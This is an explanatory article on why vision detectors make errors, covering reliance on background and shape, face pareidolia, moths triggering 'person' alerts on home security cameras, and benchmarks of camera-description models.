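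A network's design can rule out some shortcuts. The star and moon network described earlier learned to use position because each of its connections belonged to a fixed place in the image. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so it could not have learned that rule.

### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

Background is harder to study than texture, because photographers tend to put objects in the centre of typical scenes. Camera traps avoid this problem, since each camera records whatever passes in front of a fixed background. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 camera sites in the American Southwest. They trained networks on images from ten sites, then tested them on images taken at those sites on different days and on images from nine new sites in the same region, where the species were largely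 the same.

A network that classified whole images was wrong 19.1% of the time at familiar sites and 41.0% at new ones. When it received only the part of each image inside a box around the animal, the error rates were 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping out most of the background more than halved the errors, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Background alone may not explain this gap, because some background remains inside the box and the sites also differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. Adding more pictures from the same ten sites helped little. With cropped animals, training on all the images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

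Finding an animal is easier than naming its species, and detectors lost less accuracy than classifiers at new sites. The average precision of Faster R-CNN fell from about 77 at familiar sites to about 71 at new ones. When Beery and colleagues used only the most confident detection from each short burst of images, average precision was about 85 at both. An animal that blends into the background in one image may stand out in the next.

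Because of this result, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* recommends a general animal detector for all regions, followed by a classifier trained on a smaller set of local images. Researchers still use the images from the Southwest to test how well programs transfer between regions, as in *WildIng* (2026), which pairs them with pictures from the African savanna. The problem persists in *Detection and Identification of Penguins Using Appearance and Motion Features* (2026), where a detector trained on video from a fixed camera often missed penguins in front of backgrounds it had not seen in training. A version that also used motion found a moving bird that the first had missed, but both missed a bird that stood still.

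### Objects moved to new backgrounds

Camera sites differ in many ways at once. To change only the background, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, cut objects out of photographs and placed them in other scenes. They used 1,079 photographs that each contained one labelled object from 30 categories, including people, and gave each object 30 new backgrounds. They rated how well an object *o* fitted a type of place *p* by how often the two occur together:

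$$\text{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

*P* is the share of images that contain the object, the place or both. The result lies between −1 and 1, where 0 means the object and the place occur together as often as chance would predict. A pizza scores 0.87 in a pizzeria and −0.18 in a Zen garden.

On the new backgrounds, five current detectors missed between 90% (Deformable DETR) and 227% (Faster R-CNN) more objects, and YOLO26 missed 159% more. False positives fell by 33% to 61%, but this is weak evidence that unfamiliar backgrounds prevent them. Zlotnikov and colleagues had chosen backgrounds in which a detector found no objects, so the backgrounds probably contained less that could be mistaken for an object.

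Lowering the score threshold would recover only some of the missed objects. In the fifth of scenes that fitted the object worst, the share of objects with any reasonably placed box fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Detectors did best in scenes that fitted the object about as well as chance would predict, and somewhat worse in scenes that fitted it very well. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that in a familiar setting, a detector may also depend on a particular size, lighting and position, which a pasted object does not match.

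Cutting and pasting can leave traces, but the pattern was the same with five ways of blending the edges. It also appeared in unaltered photographs, with 29% to 66% more misses among the worst-fitting objects than among those in the middle of the range. In real photographs, though, an object in an odd place may also be smaller or partly hidden.

Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26 with about 11,000 extra images in which they had changed an object's background, size, angle or position. On ordinary photographs, the five versions they trained missed 9% to 21% fewer objects. They also produced 22% to 36% more boxes in total, so the improvement may have come with more false positives. Average precision rose by 1.1% to 2.6%, which suggests that the trade-off was worthwhile overall, though it might not be for the owner of a home camera.

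### Which cues person detectors use

Ordinary neural detectors may not use the head much to detect people. As more of a person was covered in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022), the performance of three such detectors declined in much the same way whether or not the head was visible. By contrast, Dalal and Triggs found that their HOG classifier relied on the head and shoulders. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) added a separate head detector because a standing person's head looks fairly similar from one person to the next and stays near the top centre of the bounding box.

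Shoulders may matter more than faces for detecting people. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, the miss rate was 15.7 percentage points higher for ALFNet and 5.2 higher for Cascade R-CNN when the left shoulder was hidden, considerably larger increases than when the nose was hidden. As with the ankles and hips, though, other parts of the body may have been hidden too. The detectors also missed more people seen from the side, where the shoulders look narrow. This is dangerous in a car, because people crossing the road are usually seen from the side.

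The evidence on skin tone concerns unequal accuracy. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* cites earlier work in which precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned pedestrians in low light, and *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that studies of face detectors consistently found darker-skinned people at a disadvantage. These differences could arise even if a detector does not use skin as a cue, because dark skin may have less contrast with a dark street, or the training images may have included too few darker-skinned people. Recolouring the skin in otherwise identical images would separate these explanations better.

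The table lists the main candidate cues. "General objects only" means that the available tests did not report separate results for people.

| Cue | Tested with person detectors? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical outline | Yes | Forest detectors trained only on standing people missed more people lying down, and one reported tree trunks. For general objects, rotation raised misses by 94% on average (Zlotnikov and colleagues). |
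| Head-and-shoulders curve | Yes, with mixed results | Hidden shoulders went with more misses (*Beyond Overall Accuracy*), but a visible head made little difference (*The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*). |
| Clothing texture | General objects only | ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with smoothed textures (Burgert and colleagues). Detectors do report empty clothes as people, but clothes also have a human outline. |
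| Skin tone | Only for differences in accuracy | Precision was lower for darker-skinned people in low light, but no test isolated skin as a cue. |
| Pavement or doorway | General objects only | New backgrounds raised misses by 90% to 227%, with people as one of 30 categories (Zlotnikov and colleagues). The tests did not single out pavements or doorways. |
| Size | Yes | Changing the size of computer-generated construction workers changed how many a detector found. For general objects, shrinking raised misses by 106% on average (Zlotnikov and colleagues). |
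| Position in the frame | General objects only | Moving an object within its photograph raised misses by 16% on average, and by almost nothing for YOLO26 (Zlotnikov and colleagues). |

The rotation result fits the idea that outlines matter. Detectors did worst when objects were tilted by 45 or 90 degrees and partly recovered at 180 degrees, where a standing person would be upside down but again tall and narrow. Rotating an object also rotates its small parts and any surface pattern, so the outline is not the only possible cause.

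The evidence that backgrounds affect detection is much stronger for missed objects than for false positives. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. But the tests with new backgrounds always included a real object, so they cannot show how often an empty doorway leads a detector to report a person.

Errors in ordinary photographs are harder to assign to one cue. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that groups a detector's errors by appearance. An engineer who works on driver assistance used it to examine a person detector and noticed a cluster of errors in pictures with horses. Precision in this group was 0.32, compared with about 0.61 for all the test images. According to the program's explanation, which a language model wrote, the horses' heads and legs caused false positives and hid people.

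If the detector mistook a horse's leg for a human one, it relied on local shape. It may instead have learned that people often sit on horses, which would make the horse a background cue. Some of the false positives could also be badly placed boxes around real riders, because every test image contained a person. The precision figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the engineer selected the group by its errors and the program added only correct detections that closely resembled them. Testing the detector on images of horses with no people in them would rule out real riders and people hidden behind the horses, but it would not show whether the legs or the whole horse caused the error.

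## Faces seen in objects, and the effect of adding animals to the training data

*Face pareidolia* is the experience of seeing a face in an object such as a power socket, a cloud or a coffee stain. People who see one usually know that nobody is there. A detector has no second step to check this, so it reports a face if a socket scores high enough.

*Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors trained only on human faces overlook most of the faces that people see in objects. The detectors report more of these faces after training on animal faces.

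### Training a face detector on animals

Hamilton and colleagues searched a collection of 5.85 billion web images for phrases such as "accidental faces". One annotator drew boxes around the illusory faces and discarded images of real people and animals, leaving about 5,000 images. The annotator also noted what each face resembled. Human-like and animal-like faces were about equally common.

Hamilton and colleagues used two versions of the RetinaFace detector, one built on MobileNet, a compact network, and the other on the larger ResNet-50. Both had trained on about 12,900 photographs of human faces. They trained each version further, replacing 90% of the original photographs with other images. One replacement set contained 22,451 animal faces from 334 species, all labelled simply as faces. They then measured average precision on illusory faces they had kept out of training.

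| Further training | MobileNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

An illusory face counts as a correct detection here, so a higher figure means the detector's results match human perception more closely. For a camera meant to find people, each of these detections would be a false positive.

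Hamilton and colleagues say that training on animal faces roughly doubled detection of illusory faces and closed about half the gap to a detector trained on them, but neither MobileNet nor ResNet-50 showed both results. Compared with further training on human faces, training on animal faces raised MobileNet's score by a factor of 1.7, closing only 29% of the gap. It more than quadrupled ResNet-50's score, closing 50% of the gap.

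Another measure also gives a low score after human-only training. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) ran RetinaFace on close-ups of 4,522 illusory faces from the same collection. The detector found a face in 51 of them (1.1%).

Adding variety to the human photographs had much less effect than adding animals. Hamilton and colleagues tried blur, noise, fog and a filter that keeps mainly edges. A few of these changes raised the score slightly, but most did not. Training on illusory faces, in turn, improved detection of real animal faces more than any other change did. In a network trained on both, the features of animal and illusory faces resembled each other and differed from those of human faces.

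The experiment replaced 90% of the training images, so a developer who added only a few hundred images of dogs would probably see a smaller effect. The experiment also does not show how many false faces the retrained detectors would report in ordinary photographs.

### Animals as faces, or animals under their own label

Hamilton and colleagues widened the *positive class*, which is everything the detector learns to report. Developers can also give animals a separate label, which should have the opposite effect. An invented detector with two features shows why. One measures how well the image matches the layout of two eyes above a mouth, and the other measures how much smooth skin is visible. Like the HOG classifier, the detector adds up the weighted features and a constant, and reports a human face (or, in the second row, any face) if the result is above zero.

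| Animals in training | Weights (layout, skin) | Constant | Human face (1, 1) | Person in a balaclava (1, 0.4) | Dog (1, 0) | Power socket (0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3 | −3.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Labelled "face" | 4, 0.5 | −3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Labelled "animal" | 1, 4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | −0.9 | −2.5 | −2.7 |

If dogs are labeled as faces, skin is no longer a reliable cue, so training gives more weight to the layout, which people and dogs share. The detector then finds the person in the balaclava, but it also reports the socket as a face because the socket has the same layout. If dogs have their own label, the layout cannot separate them from people, so training relies more on skin. This lowers the socket's score, but it also lowers the score of the person in the balaclava, whom the detector was already missing.

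There is less evidence about separate labels than about a wider positive class. When Hamilton and colleagues had a network both find faces and name their type, it confused illusory faces with animal faces more than with human ones. This suggests that a detector with an "animal" label would give that label to some illusory faces it might otherwise classify as human.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) come closer to a direct test in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*. They trained five networks to name the objects in a photograph collection from which they had removed people. One copy of each network learned all 244 remaining categories, and another learned all but the 48 animal categories. They then retrained only the last layer of each network to separate human faces from objects. The table shows how often the networks labelled 300 ordinary photographs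 and 300 illusory faces as "face".

| Network | Ordinary photographs, animals in first training | Ordinary photographs, no animals | Illusory faces, animals in first training | Illusory faces, no animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet169 | 38% | 41% | 47% | 52% |
| ResNet101 | 11% | 24% | 24% | 29% |
| VGG16 | 31% | 35% | 37% | 38% |
| VGG13 | 31% | 31% | 37% | 37% |
| VGG11 | 32% | 35% | 38% | 37% |

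Zhao and colleagues define the pareidolia effect as the percentage of illusory faces that a network accepts as faces minus the percentage of ordinary photographs that it accepts. They report that including animals in the first training strengthened the effect slightly, though the change was significant only in ResNet101. This does not clearly support Hamilton and colleagues, because the networks that had learned animals accepted fewer illusory faces on average, 36.6% compared with 38.6% for the others. The effect grew because the drop for ordinary photographs was larger, from 33.2% to 28.6%.

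That fits the idea that separate animal labels reduce false positives, especially since six of the ten categories of ordinary photographs were animals. But removing the animals also left the networks with fewer images and categories to learn from. Networks first trained on ImageNet, which is far larger, mistook only 5% to 7% of the ordinary photographs for faces, so the general variety of the training data may matter more than the animals in it.

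Two user reports suggest that detectors mistake fewer animals for people when they are also trained to label animals, though neither gives error counts. In *Helping with elevating YOLOv11's performance in Human Detection task*, a forum thread, a developer retrained a general detector on data labelled only with people, and it then mistook more dogs for humans. The developer suspected that the retraining had weakened the other categories. In *tip to fix animal bird bush detected as person*, a home-camera owner switched to MegaDetector, which has an animal label, and almost all the false "person" detections of cats and magpies disappeared. MegaDetector is also a larger network with different training images, so the animal label may not be the only reason for the improvement.

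Developers can also leave lookalikes unlabeled in the training images, as Kozlov and Osokin did with poles and tree trunks. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector trained with 2,071 unlabeled phones, wallets, banknotes and cards, but does not compare it with a detector trained without them. An older pistol classifier, described in *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017), made 191 false positives with one training set and 11 with another that included hands holding phones and pens. It also missed fewer pistols with the second set, 206 instead of 272, but that was still about two thirds of all the pistols.

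### When "animal" is only a word in the question

A separate label seems to help less when a model is given only the label's name and no labelled examples. Chen and colleagues had several models classify 3,408 illusory faces that the annotator had not judged human-like. The options were a human, animal, cartoon or alien face, or "none of the above". Two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, classified 56% and 51% of the faces as human. Among the faces that the annotator had judged animal-like, LLaVA-1.5 classified 45% as human. A network that compared each image with labelled examples from all five categories classified under 5% of the 3,408 faces as human.

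Chen and colleagues attribute this to the captions used to train such models, in which "face" nearly always means a person's face. The wording of the question also affects the results. When they listed only the category names, without describing each as a kind of face, both models classified about a tenth of a 400-image subset as "human".

Some of these answers did not depend on a face. Chen and colleagues cut each of the 400 images into 64 tiles and shuffled them, and in a separate test replaced each image with its average colour. The share of "human" answers from LLaVA-1.5 fell from 59% to 25% with shuffled tiles and to zero with plain colour. Qwen2-VL's answer was "human" for every plain patch, and also when it received no image.

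The smaller of two CLIP models at first labelled 86% of the shuffled images "human". Chen and colleagues then rewrote the category descriptions, defining "other" in concrete terms such as household objects without a face, and that share fell to 23%. But the share of intact illusory faces labelled "human" rose from 18% to 43%, probably because the new description of "human" also covered face-like patterns in objects. The contribution of each description is uncertain because they all changed at once. In forest searches, too, adding categories at the time of use reduced false "person" reports for several models, according to *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026).

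### Learning about objects in general

A network may not need animals in its training data to treat face-like objects as similar to faces. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) trained five copies of one network design on different combinations of tasks, including recognising 1,714 people by their faces and naming 423 kinds of object. It then compared the networks' internal features for 32 real faces, 32 face-like objects and 32 ordinary objects of the same kinds.

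The network trained only to recognise people represented illusory faces much like objects and hardly like real faces. The networks that had learned to name objects represented them more like real faces, even without a face category. To find out which parts of an image mattered, Gupta and Dobs gave each network a new last layer that chose between "face" and "object", then covered small areas of the illusory faces one at a time. In the network trained to recognise people and name objects, 72% of the area of the "eyes" supported "face", compared with 46% in the network trained only to recognise people, where slightly more of the area supported "object".

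Both this experiment and the one by Hamilton and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on human faces learns a narrow concept of a face. In Gupta and Dobs's experiment, the features of illusory faces became more similar to those of real faces even though the objects had their own labels. This does not rule out the expected benefit of separate labels, because features can become more similar while the last layer still separates the categories. In the later layers of the network trained on both tasks, illusory faces still resembled objects more than they resembled real faces. Gupta and Dobs did not measure how many ordinary objects each network would mistake for a face.

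Learning what animals look like is also not enough to find them in clouds. *Diamonds in the Sky* (Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses, 2026) tested CLIP and OneFormer, which can identify ten kinds of animal, on 250 cloud segments. Neither model found an animal in any of them. In 54% of 304 responses, volunteers also reported no animal before seeing a hint.

Horovicz and colleagues then used an image generator to make each cloud look more like each of nine animals. OneFormer recognised an animal in only 12% of the 2,250 altered images. Detectors mistake clouds for animals less readily than they mistake sockets for faces, perhaps because an animal's outline varies with its species and pose, while eyes and a mouth form a fairly constant pattern. The face experiments also counted detections that scored below a normal threshold, so they could pick up weaker resemblances.

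### Which textures look like faces

Hamilton and colleagues also worked out how often random detail should resemble a face. In their simplest feature-based model, a face has four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Each region must contain exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three kinds. If each kind of feature appears at random, λ times per region on average, the chance of a complete face is

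$$P = \left(\lambda e^{-\lambda} \cdot e^{-3\lambda}\right)^4 = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

The first factor in the brackets is the chance of one correct feature, and the second is the chance of no wrong ones. *P* is highest at λ = 1/4, at about one in 14,000. It falls to about one in 360,000 at λ = 0.05, as on a nearly blank wall, and to about one in nine million at λ = 1, as in dense clutter. A detector that examines thousands of positions in every image could therefore find such a pattern fairly often in moderately detailed scenes.

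Fourteen volunteers counted the faces they saw in images of random noise and reported the most at a medium level of detail. The retrained detectors, tested on 5,000 noise images, also found the most faces at a medium level of detail. Every image in the main collection was included because a person had seen a face in it. Nobody had selected the noise images this way, so they are a useful check on the main collection.

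That selection matters because detectors also make errors that people would not make. *Understanding Fake Faces* (2018) shows examples in which two face detectors marked regions that look nothing like a face. Researchers cannot use a collection of illusory faces to measure how often this happens. *PetFace* (2024), which presents a collection of animal faces, reports similar errors from a detector trained on several kinds of face. The researchers had to remove pictures centred on toys, people or random background patterns by hand, but they did not compare the detector with one trained only on human faces.

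### From faces to whole people

A person detector detects bodies, and a face may contribute little to its score. Chen and colleagues ran YOLOv8, a general detector with a "person" category, on the close-ups of illusory faces. It reported a person in 8.6% of them, far more often than RetinaFace reported a face. But in the subset of 400 images, it reported a person in 6.25% of the illusory faces and 6.5% of background patches from the same photographs, so the arrangement of eyes and mouth does not explain most of these reports. Some resemblance to a person may still have contributed, because YOLOv8 reported a person in 12.4% of the faces that the annotator considered human-like and 7.3% of the rest.

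The effect of adding whole animals to a person detector's positive class is harder to predict. A dog's face and a human face share a layout, but a dog on four legs and a person standing up have different outlines. A detector trained to report both might learn a looser criterion, such as any compact shape that stands out from the ground. It might then report many objects that don't resemble faces, as well as face-like ones such as sockets.

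## Moths, raccoons and reflections in home security cameras

Owners of home security cameras sometimes get "person" alerts for moths, mostly at night, even though a moth looks nothing like a person. On the forum of the camera maker Arlo, kinneyr2, in *Arlo Smart misidentified insects as vehicle, person and animal*, described mistakes by two cameras on consecutive nights. On the first night, one camera labelled a cloud of insects "animal". On the second, the other camera labelled a big moth "vehicle", and later the camera from the night before labelled a big moth "person". On the forum of TP-Link, another maker, XyZed (2025), in *Teach AI about spiders & moths*, complained of three false alarms in the middle of the night, when a camera classed spiders or moths moving in front of it as a person.

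These reports show that the error occurs, but not how often, because people post on a forum when something has gone wrong and nobody counts the moths that cameras ignored. In the Arlo report, flying insects received three different labels. This suggests that the images contained little detail of any kind, because if moths resembled people in some particular way, the label should usually have been "person". The two cameras were also different models, though, which could explain some of the variation.

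### From a moth to a "person" alert

Grippi (2021), in *Ask a Techspert*, interviewed Yoni Ben-Meshulam, an engineer who works on Google's Nest cameras, about how they detect people. A detector inside the camera draws boxes around people, animals, vehicles and packages in the video. The camera tracks these objects and sends alerts about events in zones that the owner has marked, such as the porch. Another program works out where a television probably is, so that the camera does not report the people on the screen.

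Ben-Meshulam says that a detector built for Google Photos would do badly in a security camera. Phone photographs are mostly centred and well lit, whereas security cameras often record blurred objects in poor light, sometimes with only an arm in view. Doorsteps and backyards are also quiet most of the time, so they provide few examples of activity for training. Google therefore added computer-generated images, including 2.5 million synthetic cats. The cameras still make mistakes. Ben-Meshulam mentions a statue taken for a person and a child on all fours taken for an animal, probably because most people in the training images were upright.

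He does not discuss insects, so we can only infer what happens to a moth in such a system. Hawk Bo Wang, a computer scientist, explains in the University of Mississippi's *News You Can Use* (2025) that many cameras switch to greyscale and use infrared light in the dark. The infrared lamps usually sit right beside the lens. According to Swann's *Preventing Insects from Triggering Your Security Cameras*, a help page from another camera maker, insects near the lens set off motion detection. Swann also says that the infrared light attracts them, but gives no evidence, and most insects can't see it.

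The moth then sets off the motion trigger. TP-Link's staff told XyZed that the basic trigger compares successive images and reacts to any difference, so raindrops set it off too. A trigger that ignores small changes still reacts to a moth close to the lens, because the moth takes up as much of the image as a person farther away.

### Size, light and blur

A 3 cm moth 10 cm from the lens appears as tall in the image as a 1.75 m person 5.8 m away, which is about where a visitor might stand on a front path. Apparent size depends on height divided by distance, and this ratio is 0.3 for both, giving an angle of about 17 degrees.

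The light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance. If an object of height *h* at distance *d* looks as tall as a person of height *H* at distance *D*, then

$$\frac{D}{d} = \frac{H}{h}, \qquad \frac{\text{light on the object}}{\text{light on the person}} = \left(\frac{D}{d}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{H}{h}\right)^2$$

For the moth, *H*/*h* is 58, so the lamp lights the moth about 3,400 times as strongly as it lights the person. The distances cancel out, so the figure is the same for a moth at 10 cm and one at 30 cm, as long as we compare each with a person who looks equally tall.

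| Object | Distance from the lens | Distance of a person who looks as tall | Light on the object, compared with that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, 1 cm | 5 cm | 8.8 m | 30,600 times |
| Moth, 3 cm | 10 cm | 5.8 m | 3,400 times |
| Moth, 3 cm | 30 cm | 17.5 m | 3,400 times |
| Cat, 25 cm tall | 1.5 m | 10.5 m | 49 times |

(The figures are somewhat too high for the nearest objects, because the lamps are a few centimetres to the side of the lens and may not point straight at them.)

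A surface's brightness in the image depends on how much light falls on it and how much of that light it reflects. Suppose the camera records brightness in proportion to the light, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the person's coat comes out at 100. A moth that reflects the same share of the light would need a value of about 340,000. Even a dark wing marking that reflects a fiftieth as much would need 6,800. The camera records both as 255, so the moth appears as a white patch with no wing pattern.

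Focus and movement remove more detail. If the lens has a 2 mm opening and is focused several metres away, it spreads each point on the moth over a disc about 2 mm wide, which is enough to hide the legs and antennae. If the moth flies at one metre per second and each exposure lasts a fifteenth of a second, it travels 6.7 cm during the exposure and leaves a streak about 10 cm long and 3 cm wide. A moth flying upwards would leave a pale upright shape roughly three times as tall as it is wide, much like a person standing in a dark yard. These figures are plausible assumptions, not measurements from a particular camera.

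The classifier then has to label this shape, often from a short list. Tom's Guide's *Google vs. Ring vs. Arlo*, a comparison of cameras from six companies, found that Nest, Arlo, Wyze and Eufy cameras could label animals or pets, while Blink's could label only people and vehicles. It mentions no label for insects. A classifier that uses a softmax might choose "person" only because the other labels fit worse. The makers do not say whether their cameras use a softmax, and nobody seems to have tested which features of a moth raise the score for "person".

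Infrared light can also cause a detector to miss people. When a camera reduces its exposure because of a bright moth, everything behind the moth gets darker. If the camera lets in a twentieth of the light, the coat in the example drops from 100 to 5 and the person nearly disappears. Wang describes a similar problem with headlights and reflective surfaces, whose glare can temporarily blind the sensor, and warns that intruders might exploit this. At dusk or near a street lamp, the camera may also stay in colour mode with too little light, which makes the images grainy.

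### What could stop the moth alerts

Moving the lamp away from the lens should reduce the problem. If the lamp is 3 metres from the camera, a moth in front of the lens would be about 3 metres from the light. If the person is 5.8 metres from the lamp, the moth would get only about four times as much light as the person, instead of 3,400 times as much. Moths near the lamp would still be bright, but at 3 metres from the lens they would look as small as a person 175 metres away.

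A camera could also wait to send an alert until it has drawn a "person" box in several images over two seconds. This would exclude a passing moth but keep a person walking by. At a distance of 10 cm, a lens with a 110-degree view covers a strip only 29 cm wide, which a moth flying at one metre per second crosses in 0.3 seconds. At 5.8 metres, the view is nearly 17 metres wide, and a person takes about 12 seconds to walk across it. The rule would not exclude a spider on its web or a moth that circles the lamp, and it would miss someone who only briefly reaches into view.

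Swann suggests lowering the sensitivity, cleaning the camera regularly, and placing it away from plants and bright lights. Cleaning removes spider webs, and a camera that attracts fewer insects should have fewer false alarms without missing more people. Lowering the sensitivity is riskier because a trigger that ignores more changes in the image may also ignore a distant person.

XyZed asked TP-Link for an "insect" label, so that users could correct the camera's mistakes. TP-Link's staff advised relabelling the events as "motion", and asked for a video if the camera still classed insects as people after several corrections. The corrections may not have improved the camera's detection. XyZed first wrote that relabelling a neighbourhood cat as "pet" had stopped the alerts, but later explained that the alerts had stopped because they had turned off motion notifications. Arlo's users can donate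 their videos, which the company may add to its training data. Videos of moths would then serve as hard negatives, like the poles and tree trunks that Intel's engineers collected.

### Four visitors and 400 triggers

A detector that rarely mistakes a moth for a person can still send mostly false alerts, because a camera may record far more moths than visitors. Suppose 400 events trigger a camera on a summer night, and people cause four of them. The detector reports 95% of the people and mistakes 2% of everything else for a person. It sends 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 true alerts and 396 × 0.02 = 7.9 false ones, so about two in three alerts are false. The maker could still advertise 98% accuracy, since the detector classifies about 392 of the 400 events correctly.

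The same detector does much better or worse under other conditions, as these invented examples show.

| Conditions | Triggers | Caused by people | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer night | 400 | 4 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 32% |
| Winter night with few insects | 40 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 84% |
| Camera facing a busy pavement | 400 | 200 | 190 | 4 | 98% |
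| Remote cabin with no visitors | 400 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0% |

The owner of a remote cabin would therefore learn very little from a trial on a busy pavement. For nine in ten alerts on the summer night to be correct, the detector could mistake at most about one in 940 moths and other non-person events for a person, instead of one in 50.

If a higher threshold lowered the false rate from 2% to 0.5% and the share of people detected from 95% to 80%, the owner would get about 59 false alerts over 30 such nights instead of 238. But the camera would miss 24 visits instead of six.

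Real errors also come in clusters. One moth circling the lamp can set off the trigger dozens of times, and if the detector mistakes it for a person once, it will probably do so again. An average of eight false alerts could mean none on most nights and fifty on one. The assumption of 400 triggers is high, but XyZed reported about a hundred motion events in rainy weather.

Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of these rates for home cameras. Tom's Guide ranked the six companies' features and found that their detection of vehicles, animals and packages worked well, but it did not count false alerts or missed people. Owners cannot easily count the misses, because the camera may not record a person who does not trigger it. A proper test would require recording continuously for several weeks and checking all the video, including the parts that set off no alert.

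### Cameras that describe what happened

Some camera makers now use vision-language models to write a sentence about each event. Google's *Gemini for Home* announcement contrasts the old alert, "person detected", with a description of a postal worker who puts a package on the porch and walks away. According to Google's post for developers, software on the camera selects important images and sends them, with information about the event, to Google's servers, where the Gemini model writes the description. An event that the camera's software overlooks may therefore never get a good description, however capable the larger model is.

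A model that can use any word could identify a moth correctly, but it can also wrongly report things for which older cameras had no label. The Wall Street Journal collected examples of mistaken alerts in an article that To Vima republished. A Ring camera on Long Island reported a dark-coloured bear on the paved area outside a house, but the animal was a raccoon. In Florida, Vanessa Soderstrom's Blink camera alerted her to someone at the sliding glass door after mistaking her niece's reflection for a visitor. Another alert reported a brown bear in the yard, but it was Soderstrom sweeping in brown clothes. A Wyze camera in Houston repeatedly mistook a neighbour's brake lights for a house fire.

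These are different kinds of error for a person detector. The reflection was a false positive, although it showed a real person. Failing to recognize Soderstrom in brown clothes as a person was a false negative. The raccoon error was neither, because the camera correctly reported an animal but named the wrong species. The camera's owner, Tauf Chowdhury, still worried that the "bear" might be a person, since a bear and a person could have similar proportions.

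Brown clothing, a bent posture or both could explain why Soderstrom resembled a bear, but the article reports no test to show which mattered. The camera also once reported a person jumping from a roof when Soderstrom had only stood up quickly behind a porch screen, which the article suggests may have distorted the image.

Scale may partly explain the mistake with the raccoon. A raccoon 30 cm tall at 3 metres looks roughly as large as a 90 cm bear at 9 metres. On flat ground, a camera mounted 2.5 metres up could distinguish them by the position of their feet, about 40 degrees below the horizontal for the raccoon and 16 degrees for the bear. A flying moth isn't touching the ground, so this method could misjudge its distance and estimate it to be the size of a person.

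David Doermann, a computer scientist, told the Journal that such systems recognise patterns very well but "really don't have any common sense", a comment repeated in the University at Buffalo's *Security cameras are failing spectacularly at common sense* (2026). Common sense includes knowing how rare bears are. Suppose a raccoon crosses a yard every night, a bear comes once in three years, and a model mistakes the raccoon for a bear on 1% of its visits. Even if the model recognises every bear, it will report about 11 false bears for each real one. A camera that took local wildlife into account could require stronger evidence before reporting a bear, but it would then be more likely to miss a real one.

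The makers acknowledged the errors. Dave Crosby, a co-founder of Wyze, said its descriptions were usually accurate and improved with user feedback, but that there were billions of unique situations to learn. A Ring spokesman said descriptions might occasionally be imprecise and that the company used customer feedback to improve them. Neither gave an error rate. More than 100 million Ring and Blink devices are active, but the company did not disclose how many customers use the AI features, so the examples cannot show how common such errors are.

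Reviewers found similar problems in Google's system. Ars Technica's *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* (2025) reports that Gemini described the reviewer's dogs as deer. After he corrected it, Gemini reported wildlife less often, though it sometimes still described a deer that was "probably" a dog. It also reported a person in the family room when the video showed nobody there. When the husband of a reviewer for The Verge left the house with a shotgun, the system detected him but mistook the shotgun for a garden tool in its alert.

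### Tests on home camera footage

Wyze has published a larger test of such models. For *OpenHome*, Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) collected 1,118 clips that camera owners had posted on the company's forum and wrote 2,254 multiple-choice questions about them. Night-time clips account for 46% of the questions, and infrared night-time clips for 22%. Some questions are about what is visible, such as which animal appears, and others are about the order of events or what the homeowner should do.

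The best of 32 models, Gemini 4 Argon, answered 81.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the same letter every time would give at most 26.9%. Even the best model had difficulty counting and putting events in order. The best model with publicly available weights trailed the best closed model by 16.3 percentage points on questions about what was visible and by 37.4 points on questions about intentions and responses.

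An accuracy of 81.2% does not mean that 19% of alerts would be wrong. Wang and colleagues wrote wrong answers that differed from the right one in a single detail. After two rounds of rewriting, they discarded questions that three models could still answer without the video. They ran each model at its lowest reasoning setting and gave it one small image per second, up to 64 images. A moth that crosses the view in 0.3 seconds would usually fall between two images, and otherwise appear in only one.

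The questions may also favour GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two of the top four models, because both helped to draft them. Nine people did, however, check the facts against the videos. The company also sells cameras that use such models, so this is not an independent test of its products.

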